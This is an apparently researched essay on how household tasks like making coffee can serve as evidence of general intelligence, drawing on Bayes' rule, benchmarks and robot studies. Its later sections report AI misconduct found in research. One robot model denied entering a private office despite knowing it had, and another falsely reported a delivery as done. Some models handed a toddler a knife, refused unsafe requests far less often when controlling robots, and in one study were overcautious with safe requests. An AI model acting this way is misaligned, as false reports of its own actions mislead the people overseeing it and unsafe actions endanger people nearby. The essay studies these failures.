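It is also unclear whether a physical AGI is always an AGI, although the name suggests that it is. A robot might solve unfamiliar problems around the house as well as a capable person but know nothing about contract law or calculus. It could arguably be a physical AGI without being an AGI. Some roboticists avoid this problem by requiring more than physical skill. At the highest level in *Toward Embodied AGI*, a robot must understand human emotions and social life as well as the laws of physics.

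The psychologist Alison Gopnik would object to both terms. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because different problems require different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly but are poor at long-term planning. If Gopnik is right, there is no fact about whether general intelligence includes physical skill. People who use the term can only say which abilities they mean, and "physical AGI" is useful to the extent that it makes them do so.

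## How far a passed or failed test should change belief

Even if two people agree on a definition of AGI, with or without physical skill, they still have to decide how much seeing a robot make a pot of coffee in a stranger's kitchen should change their minds. That depends as much on how likely a system that is not an AGI would be to succeed as on how likely an AGI would be.

### Bayes' rule and a pot of coffee

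Bayes' rule combines these two chances. If $A$ stands for "the system is an AGI" and $E$ for the result of the test, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

After a test, the odds that the system is an AGI equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of the result if the system is an AGI, divided by the chance of the same result if it is not. A ratio above 1 should raise confidence, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

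Nobody has measured these chances for a real test, so the numbers in the following examples are illustrative. An observer starts 10% confident that the robot is an AGI, which means odds of 1 to 9. An AGI would pass the coffee test with probability 0.8, and a system that is not an AGI would pass with probability 0.2. If the robot passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the odds become 4 to 9, and the observer should be about 31% confident. If it fails, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, the odds become 1 to 36, and confidence should drop to about 3%.

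Now suppose companies have been training their robots to make coffee, so a system that isn't an AGI passes with probability 0.7. A pass then has a ratio of only 0.8/0.7, and confidence rises from 10% to about 11%, even if the coffee is just as good.

Suppose instead that nobody has trained for the test, but the robot's weak gripper drops full jugs. Even an AGI would then pass with probability 0.3, while other systems still pass with probability 0.2. If the robot fails, the ratio is 0.7/0.8, and confidence falls only to about 9%.

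| Situation | Chance an AGI passes | Chance another system passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training, good hardware | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Robots trained for the task | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% | 7% |
| Poor hardware | 0.3 | 0.2 | 14% | 9% |

Necessary and sufficient tests are the extreme cases, in which one of these chances is 0 or 1 and a single result can settle the matter. With any other test, the conclusion also depends on how confident someone was beforehand. If two people agree that the robot's pass has a ratio of 4, the one who began at 1% confidence should end at only about 4%, while the one who began at 50% should end at 80%.

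The chance that a system without general intelligence passes is probably the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on which systems people choose to build. Hall in effect argued that this chance is low, because nobody would send a robot into kitchens just to make coffee when they could build a coffeemaker into the robot.

### Training for the test

Training for a test can raise a narrow system's chance of passing from nearly zero to nearly one, but it can't raise an AGI's chance much, because an AGI would probably have passed anyway. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of AGI once developers train for the test, even if nobody cheats and the task stays the same.

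The best-known public version of the Turing test was the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs tried to pass for human. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls that entrants needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps even more than they needed to show intelligence. A judge in 1950 might reasonably have taken a misspelled word as a sign of a person, but it became much weaker evidence once programmers knew that judges thought this way.

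The same result can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence depending on its date. If a robot had made coffee in an unfamiliar home in 2009, when hardly anyone was working on the task, it would have been remarkable evidence. If a robot did it today, one would want to know what its makers had trained it on before judging the result.

### Failures caused by the equipment

Software tests show how much the equipment around a system can affect its results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them at first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official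 setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory-management features. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports both, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup, which provides all the necessary information but leaves the model to decide what to write down. On that view, the lower score partly reflects the model's own limits, because knowing what to write down is part of the ability being tested.

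A robot can fail a task because of poor movement control, even if its planning is sound. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared ways for general-purpose models that handle images and text to control a robot. When the models had to specify the gripper's position directly, they failed in most episodes, and a stronger model with more time to reason didn't close the gap. They succeeded far more often when they gave short instructions to a controller already trained in movement, especially if they also marked the target on the camera image. Testing only direct control would have underestimated what the models could plan. But the combined system's success also depends on the controller, so the planner doesn't deserve all the credit.

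A remote human operator's results with a kitchen robot help to estimate the probabilities in Bayes' rule. If the operator can make coffee with the robot in eight homes out of ten, 0.8 is a more reasonable guess than 0.3 for the chance that an AGI controlling the same robot would pass. If the robot then fails under the control of its own software, that counts heavily against the software being an AGI.

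### Combining several tests

The observer could also run another test. If it too has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the results are independent, the ratios multiply. Two passes give a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9 and confidence to about 64%.

Two tests are independent here if, among AGIs and separately among other systems, passing one makes a system no more or less likely to pass the other. Tests often fail this condition. Suppose the tests are making coffee and making tea, and every robot that can do one can do the other. Once a robot has passed the coffee test, passing the tea test has a ratio of 1, so confidence stays at 31%.

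Most pairs of tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that, of the systems that have made coffee, 90% of AGIs and 60% of others could also fix a dripping tap. Fixing the tap then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and passing both tests raises the probability of AGI to 40%. The best follow-up is therefore a task that a narrow robot would probably fail even after passing the previous one.

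### Do machines' abilities go together?

In people, different mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test is likely to do fairly well on puzzles with shapes. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single number per person that typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. The pattern is one reason an employer can learn something useful from a short exam. If machines' abilities also go together, a few tests could reveal a lot about their untested abilities.

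They do look similar on written tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 language models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found 75% with 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90%, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

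Part of this may come from how companies develop models. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so unrelated skills rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some of the pattern but far from all of it. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might correlate their scores even without a shared ability to reason. The pattern may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from late 2024 onward, when companies began to specialize in reasoning. The later figure comes from only four models, so I wouldn't rely on it.

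A strong general factor is also not the same as AGI. Ilić and Gignac point out that in people the correlations appear at every level of ability, and a group of weak models could show them too. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether the models showed intelligence or something more like accumulated learning.

An overall correlation also doesn't mean that machines have human strengths and weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues had models and people play a game of opening boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. The 11 human players did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty had been remembering. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description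 was added to the picture, although the text contained no new information. An examiner who knew only how people find the game would have looked for poor memory and missed the models' difficulty with pictures.

How far a physical test should change belief depends largely on whether mental and physical abilities go together in machines. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned nine models that answer questions about images into robot controllers by the same method and tested them in three simulated environments. In one environment, the models that were better at answering questions also controlled the robot better. In the other two, there was no apparent relationship. Of the nine, the smallest model came last in the first environment, first in another and a close second in the third. Extra training on skills such as pointing and judging distances improved the models' answers without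 improving their control of the robot.

Starting from one of these models worked much better than starting from nothing in two of the environments, so general knowledge helps. But the models' relative general ability was a poor predictor of which would make the best controller. Zhang and colleagues did not test physical robots, in which friction and worn parts could further weaken the relationship between general ability and performance as a controller.

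Inferring general ability from physical skill is also risky. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found that robot models lose some of the language ability of the models they come from, and that their actions go wrong after simple changes in wording. A person who can follow "put the carrot on the plate" can also follow a paraphrase of it, but testers have to check whether a robot can.

When abilities are correlated, passing one test is better evidence of breadth, but another test of the same kind adds less because its result is easier to predict. Written and physical tests seem loosely enough related that each can still add evidence to the other.

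### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

A chess grandmaster is almost certainly intelligent in other ways, but a chess program may not be. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general ability to learn that would have worked for many other subjects. A machine such as Deep Blue can have the same skill without that ability.

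François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can give a program skill through either built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme example was a program that stores good actions for a huge number of situations and, when it meets a new one, looks up the most similar. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game. It resembles Blockhead but could be built, because it needs entries only for situations similar to those it will meet. OpenAI Five, a real example of skill gained from training data, beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

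Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value them. Priors are what the system already has built in about the task, and experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training and the system's starting knowledge have prepared it for. If one robot needs 20 demonstrations to learn to make coffee and another, with similar built-in knowledge, needs 10,000 to reach the same standard, they are equally skilled, but the one that needed 20 is more intelligent by this definition.

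Chollet placed the coffee test in the middle of his scale of generalization. A robot that passed would show "broad generalization," the ability to cope with unforeseen situations in one area, such as housework. General intelligence would require "extreme generalization," the ability to take on entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. He also argued that skill at a task can never demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of skills. That seems right if "demonstrate" means "prove", but skill can still be evidence of intelligence when there is good reason to think it did not come from programming or training specific to the task.

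Intelligence may also involve more than learning. An elderly doctor who is slow to pick up new procedures but makes brilliant diagnoses is surely still intelligent. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That is enough for a test of efficient learning to provide evidence of intelligence.

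Chollet's definition is hard to apply because its formula measures information by the length of the shortest possible computer program, which nobody can calculate in general, so testers need a substitute. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the puzzle games, counts actions. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and the machine takes 100, the machine scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, for that level. This measures how much experience the player needed within the game but not how much it had beforehand, and a language model may have absorbed more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

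ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more actions than people. With OpenAI's memory features, though, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is good evidence of efficient learning, better than a high score on a knowledge test would be. ARC Prize did not call it proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

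Developers can target even a test designed to resist skill they supply through training or built-in knowledge. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 asks solvers to infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the winning score in the test's annual contest rose from 24% to 91% in a year. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard and attributes top performance to many complementary choices of design and training, with no single decisive component. That suggests that some of the intelligence behind the score was the designer's. But the solver still had to work out rules for puzzles it hadn't seen, so its developers can't have supplied all of the skill behind the gain.

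*PotARCin* (2026) offers a useful check of whether a system that has found a rule can use it in closely related ways. In a kitchen test, an examiner might ask a robot that has made coffee to make half as much, or to find the mistake when someone else's attempt produces only hot water.

### Tasks that nobody reveals in advance

Ng proposes to solve this by keeping the task secret. In his Turing-AGI test, the candidate is either a machine or a skilled professional, with access to a computer, the internet and ordinary software such as video calling. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-center operator, then take real calls and get regular feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

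Ng objects that most AI benchmarks fix their questions in advance, so developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge who can invent any job is much harder to prepare for. In terms of Bayes' rule, keeping the job secret lowers the chance that a narrow system passes while leaving an AGI's chance about the same. The training period also requires the candidate to learn something during the test, which partly meets Chollet's demand.

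Passing on one job is still limited evidence, because a company might guess that judges will favor call centers, and a narrow system might get lucky. The result would be much stronger if several judges chose jobs independently. The test also takes place entirely on a computer, so a pass would not be evidence of physical skill. A physical version could apply the same idea by having the judge arrive at an unfamiliar house, look around and decide what needs doing.

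Another way to stop developers from preparing is to generate tasks at random. *AGITB* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes tests in which a system must predict streams of binary signals. Even a short pattern of five steps with ten signals each has about 26 billion permitted forms, so memorizing them all is impractical. But developers can still practice on random tasks if they have the program that generates them. Chollet had already noticed this weakness in video-game benchmarks, and it could also affect the Tong test. Šprogar avoids it by forbidding any training beforehand, which rules out today's language models. The same condition would be strange for a kitchen robot, since even Hall's 10-year-old had years of experience.

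### How many homes are enough?

Thirty unfamiliar homes, the number in one recent robot demonstration, may sound like a lot. But if a robot really failed in 10% of homes, it would still have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a failure, because $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. The highest failure rate compatible with a perfect run, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of $p$ for which

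$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

which is about 9.5%. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. By that rule, showing that a robot fails in no more than 1% of homes would take about 300 homes in a row without a failure. With a single failure in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

A possible failure rate of 10% matters more for some purposes than for others. Thirty varied homes are plenty to show that the robot isn't relying on a map of one kitchen, but far too few to show that it is safe around toddlers or can cope with a burst pipe, since neither may come up. The calculation also assumes that the homes are a fair sample. If they are 30 apartments with identical kitchens in the same building, the evidence is closer to what one home would provide than to what 30 varied homes would.

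### What makes a physical test informative

A good physical test should be hard for narrow systems without becoming much harder for an AGI. The simplest way to do this is to choose the chores on the day, without announcing them beforehand. The chores should also differ as much as the homes do. A system is less likely to rely on the same trained routine for making coffee, folding a fitted sheet and working out why a lamp won't turn on than for making coffee, tea and cocoa.

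Nobody should help the robot remotely. If an operator can take over whenever the robot gets stuck, almost any robot with decent hands may pass, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1. Where safety requires someone on standby, the examiner can count each intervention as a failure.

The makers should also report every attempt. Suppose a narrow robot succeeds one time in five, and its makers film ten independent attempts and publish the best. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. An AGI would almost certainly succeed at least once too, so the film raises confidence only from 10% to about 11%, the same as when robots train for the task. Viewers could learn far more from the same film if they knew about the other nine attempts.

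Testers should also limit practice, for example to the week that Hall allowed the child, and record what the robot had learned before practice began. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the robot learned the chore quickly or already knew it.

Finally, a remote operator should attempt the same chores with the same robot. If the operator succeeds in 27 of 30 homes and the robot on its own succeeds in 26, its control is close to human level for that kind of work, even if a person using their own hands would have succeeded in all 30.

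## Controlled experiments on machines acting in the physical world

A robot that fails to make coffee may have gone to the wrong room, misread the label on a jar or dropped the cup. Experimenters can tell these causes apart by taking away part of the job. For example, they can have the AI control a robot without arms, or let a person do the lifting, and see whether it still fails.

### Planning without hands

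Some companies' robots run on two AI systems, a language model that decides what to do and a vision-language-action model that carries it out. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) wanted to test only the language model. At the AI company Andon Labs, they tested six language models, one at a time, on passing the butter with a small wheeled robot that had a camera and a tray but no arms. The models controlled the robot with simple commands, such as driving forward or taking a photo, and could send messages to people.

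The researchers split this errand into five parts. The robot had to find packages near the exit, work out which one probably contained butter (a paper bag with a snowflake on it), notice that the person who wanted the butter had left their desk, wait until the person confirmed taking it, and plan a long route in steps of at most four meters. Each model made 30 runs, five of each part and five of the whole errand.

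The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its runs. Three people who steered the same robot with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand, averaged 95%. The robot's limitations therefore can't explain the gap. The models did worst on tasks that required attention to people. None of them handled the empty desk correctly in any of 30 attempts. Grok 4, for example, reported that the butter had arrived and went back to its charger six seconds later.

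Some of the individual scores are misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on planning the long route, at 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line toward the kitchen, regardless of walls, until the robot happened to drift around the corner. Opus 4.1 failed every run of the butter bag task, but in one run it identified the right bag and then got lost while trying to take a closer look. Small differences between models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of one run out of 30 over Opus 4.1, also mean little.

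Another way to test a machine without hands is to have a person carry out its instructions. In an informal trial in London in 2025, someone made coffee in their own home by following Claude Sonnet 4.5's directions and sending it photos. Claude mistook a saucepan for a kettle and stopped looking for one, although there was a real kettle on a counter it never asked to see. It also mistook cocoa for the instant coffee right next to it, and failed to notice that the pan was not on the burner it had chosen. The result was drinkable, but one reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without help.

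The same reader used the count to estimate how long a task Claude could handle. An experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, so Claude made one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If such mistakes occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of getting through $t$ minutes of work without one is $e^{-t/2.3}$. This falls to one half at

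$$t = 2.3 \times \ln 2 \approx 1.6 \text{ minutes}$$

With only three mistakes to go on, the true figure could be anywhere from about half a minute to eight minutes.

Other people repeated the trial with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier apartment, and GPT-5.5 needed six minutes in a kitchen next to the front door. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 failed badly in another home. At one point Claude advised telling the espresso machine's owner that it was broken, when the real problem was that Claude had pointed out the wrong power button.

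These are single trials in different kitchens, so they are a poor way to rank the models. The helpers also knew where everything was, and the one in London sometimes guessed what Claude meant instead of following its instructions literally. Nobody compared the models with a person giving directions from the same photos, a task that is probably harder than it sounds.

A model can also operate a robot by writing software for it. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no expertise in robotics to program a robot dog. The team that could use Claude got more done, but Claude Opus 4.1 on its own could not work out how to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. Without human help, it was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. The experiment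 mostly measures programming, and the people were amateurs, but it shows how quickly a result like Opus 4.1's can go out of date.

### Planning with a body

Ruaridh Mon-Williams and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh connected GPT-4 to a robot arm in a system called ELLMER, described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In one task, a tired host expecting friends asks for a hot drink and a plate decorated with an animal. GPT-4 has to infer that coffee would meet the request, break the job into steps such as opening a drawer and pouring, and write code for each step. A camera tracks objects, and a force sensor lets the arm adjust how hard it pulls or how much it pours.

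ELLMER showed that a robot using a language model can make coffee in response to a vague request. However, the robot worked in a laboratory, and GPT-4 adapted its code from a library of examples the researchers had prepared. Hall's protocol for the coffee test would allow such a library but would require unfamiliar surroundings.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in simulation. Each language model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This setup limits practice on the task, but not what the model learned beforehand.

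The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks, but in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. The four tasks were playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, and walking to a goal, which every other model also did in every episode. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 episodes.

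A failure on the dishwasher task is hard to attribute to planning, since the instruction is only to put one dish in a rack. The piano and abacus tasks require the model to work something out, but the keys and beads are always in the same place on the instrument and can't slip out of the robot's fingers. Another task was to pour water through a coffee dripper without spilling more than 5%, so a benchmark for humanoids now includes part of the coffee test.

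*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much higher score for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the same kind of humanoid in a simulator. After seeing demonstrations, the model succeeded in 111 of 126 episodes, or 88%. But the full set has 180 episodes, and the missing 54 all belong to two of the six tasks. One of those tasks has no results, and the model succeeded in two of six attempts at the other. If those two tasks are harder than the rest, 88% overstates how well the model would do on the full set.

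### Handling objects

Vision-language-action models learn from recordings of robots. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested whether a language model could handle objects without such training. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model received three camera images and the robot's position, chose where each gripper should go next, and then received the result. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements, and no other AI model was involved.

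GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 trials (22%), outscoring all 40 specialized models on the public leaderboard, the best of which scored 19%.

Astra and the specialized models succeeded at different tasks. Astra arranged numbers to make the largest possible value in 60% of trials, while no specialized model reached 5%. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best specialized model did in 59% of trials. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out the right tile but failed all 50 trials, while the best specialized model succeeded in 90%. Astra poured liquid into a cup, a skill needed for making coffee, in only 4% of trials, compared with 42% for the best specialized model.

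The comparison was not quite even, because the language models received a written description of each task and its scoring, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the specialized models with that text. This may explain some of Astra's narrow lead over the specialized models, but not its large advantage over other language models, since GPT-5.5 had the same description and controls and succeeded in under 1% of trials.

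Other teams compared Astra with specialized models on easier and harder movements. The robotics company Galbot covered both kinds of movement in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple used physical robots with one arm, two arms and a mobile base in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026).

| Study | Tasks | World | General model | Specialized model |
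|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 42 tasks with two arms, 2,100 trials | Simulated | 22% success | 19% (the best of 40) |
| Galbot | Ten tasks, mostly picking up and placing with one arm, 50 trials | Simulated | 98% success | 36% |
| Galbot | Ten tasks with humanlike hands, 50 trials | Simulated | 17 points out of 100 | 44 points |
| Bagherieh and colleagues | 12 tasks, 108 trials | Real | 96% success | About 26%, inferred from the ratio of failure rates |

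The result depends heavily on the movements involved. A general model does well when the robot only has to pick up the right object and put it in the right place, because the main difficulty is identifying the object and where it goes. Knowing what to do is not much help when several fingers have to press on an object at once, because closing the hand can push the object away.

Galbot also combined the two kinds of model. A specialized model proposed each movement, and Astra approved or replaced it. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, compared with 13 for Astra alone, although Astra supplied only 14% of the steps. With humanlike hands, the pair scored 62 points. Each model made up for some of the other's weaknesses, which is further evidence that planning and motor control are separate abilities.

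Results here also depend on the method of control, as they did in *Toward Agentic Robotics*. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller or used simple tools.

The Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports on a simulated contest in which four leading general models were better than a specialized model at following instructions and understanding space, but all were worse at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model evidently had enough motor skill for the task but lacked the common sense to use the handles.

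*VICTR* (2026) includes a small trial in which Astra controlled a two-armed robot after receiving ten demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a model trained for robots. *VICTR* concludes that Astra plans well but that robot-specific models still carry out the movements better.

Most of these scores also ignore speed. In one of Galbot's simulations, 30 seconds of movement took 250 requests to Astra, which averaged 40 seconds each. The simulator paused while Astra processed each request, for a total of nearly three hours. A real robot this slow would have time to pick up a cup standing on a table, but not to catch one that was tipping over.

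Bagherieh and colleagues found that letting their system carry its memory from one attempt to the next cut its failure rate on RoboDojo tasks to less than a quarter of what it had been. It would now succeed in at least 78% of trials even if it had failed every time without memory. Astra had scored 22% on RoboDojo two months earlier, although differences in tasks and setup may explain part of the gap.

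### The same situations in text and in a robot

In the Tong test, Peng and colleagues imagined a small child asking a household robot for sharp scissors. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, tried something similar in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. They put the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as hypothetical cases in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but often not when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

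Because the models and situations were the same, the gap must come from one or more of the things that change when a model controls a robot.

One difference is that a robot's model has to recognize a toddler in an image, whereas a model given a text that mentions a toddler is told that one is there. If the robot's model mistakes the toddler for an adult, bringing the knife is sensible given what it perceived.

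The model must also understand which facts matter. When a short text mentions both a toddler and a knife, it is almost obvious that the subject is safety. But a room contains hundreds of things, and nothing marks the knife as important. The model might see the child when it enters, pick up the knife several steps later and never connect the two.

The last is judgement. A model may see the danger and understand it, and still carry on with the task it was given.

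Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the models often failed to understand their environment, which could explain the knife. It is a weaker excuse for the denials, because a model that suspects it has entered a private office can say so, and if a blurry image leaves it unsure, the honest answer is to say that.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the model the same written list of objects in both settings, so that it doesn't have to recognize them. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) made such a comparison and found that refusals of unsafe requests still fell sharply when models controlled a robot, from 72% in text to 18% on a physical robot in one set of trials. *SayDo* (2026), which also compared text with robot control, reports that models mostly notice the hazard. It suggests adding a monitor that checks each movement, such as pouring, before the robot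 makes it.

Perception errors therefore do not explain all the failures, at least for the models and situations in those two studies. In *SayDo*, GPT models also tended to be too cautious in certain kinds of scene, even when the request was safe, which suggests that they were reacting to the type of scene instead of reasoning about the specific one.

A model with good judgement can also fail because of poor perception. During the butter experiment, a model tried to warn people about some stairs by driving the robot closer to take a picture, but it could not control the robot precisely enough and the robot went over the edge.

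These results matter for general intelligence as well as for safety. If an adult says that nobody should give a toddler a knife, we can be fairly confident that they won't do it themselves. The experiments show that this inference is unreliable for current models, which can state a rule correctly in conversation and fail to apply it when the situation reaches them through a camera, one step at a time.

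Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed their simulations to bring out failures, and they warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates. The chance that a robot gives a toddler a knife on any given errand is the chance that such a situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the robot then fails. The simulation can estimate only the second. If the situation arose at a hypothetical rate of one errand in 1,000, and the robot failed 30% of the time as in the simulation, a toddler would get a knife in about three errands out of 10,000. That would still be far too many for a product in millions of homes.

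The simulation alone also cannot show how a model would behave in a real kitchen. A model might recognize a toddler more easily in a photograph than in a simulator's graphics, or less easily if the toddler is half hidden behind a table. Researchers can check for such differences by repeating some of the situations on a physical robot. For refusals of unsafe requests, the rates in simulation and on the robot differed by only one percentage point.

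Simulators are less dependable for movement. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compared five robot models in a popular simulator and on a real two-armed robot. The model that ranked first in the simulator ranked fourth on the robot. After the researchers fixed errors in how the simulator handled contact between objects, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. The original simulator ranking had partly reflected how much each model benefited from those errors.

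### Can people tell who is in control?

In some experiments, observers judge whether a program or a person is controlling a robot. Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska published one in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Participants sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and shared a simple button-pressing task with it. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes another participant did from a different room. The program varied its reaction times within the normal human range.

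Participants recognized human control more often than they would have by guessing, but they could not reliably tell when the program was in control. The researchers concluded that the robot had passed a nonverbal Turing test.

The program had passed the test by pressing buttons at slightly irregular intervals. It could not have made coffee, passed the butter or done other manual tasks. The experiment showed that timing, which is easy to program, is part of what makes a robot seem human. Seeming human is therefore weak evidence of competence, for much the same reason that typing errors were weak evidence of intelligence in the Loebner Prize.

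A robot can also do a task competently without seeming human. One that stops for 40 seconds before each movement is obviously a machine, even if it sorts every object correctly. In the butter experiment, the models were faster than people on successful runs, so an observer who timed the runs might have told models from people without learning which did the job better.

### Robots run by general models

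GPT-5.5 could direct a person to make a cup of coffee in six minutes, but it succeeded in fewer than one in 100 trials when it had to direct two robot arms. The person had found the right grip, noticed when something was slipping and made hundreds of small corrections without needing instructions. A high score on text tests, or even success through a human helper, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do the same job with a robot.

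Astra's success with the same controls still surprised many people. The journalist Kai Williams writes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that OpenAI had advertised the model's skill with computers, including three-dimensional modeling, which led people to wonder whether it could also control robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the breakthrough of such off-the-shelf models perhaps the most surprising recent development in robotics. They cite the RoboDojo results and a separate study by Yang and colleagues as evidence that Astra beats the best vision-language-action models at handling objects.

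The new lead has lasted through several releases. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranked general language models first and second in November, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground had followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

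Astra may have succeeded because it had learned robot movements in training. OpenAI employs roboticists, so the training data may well have included some. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested this by asking general models to produce detailed movements instead of choosing a target for the gripper. Astra could do this to some extent, but its performance dropped substantially. The paper concludes that Astra's success does not come mainly from learned robot actions. It seems more likely that Astra is good at working out where things are and where they should go, a skill also useful in three-dimensional modeling, and that ordinary software then controls the robot's joints.

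If a general model runs the robot, making coffee successfully may become better evidence of AGI than it would have been a few years ago, because the model also has abilities that a robot trained only on kitchens lacks. The examiner would still have to check that the general model was making the decisions in the kitchen, rather than a specialized controller trained to make coffee.

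## Robots at work in homes and factories, and filmed demonstrations

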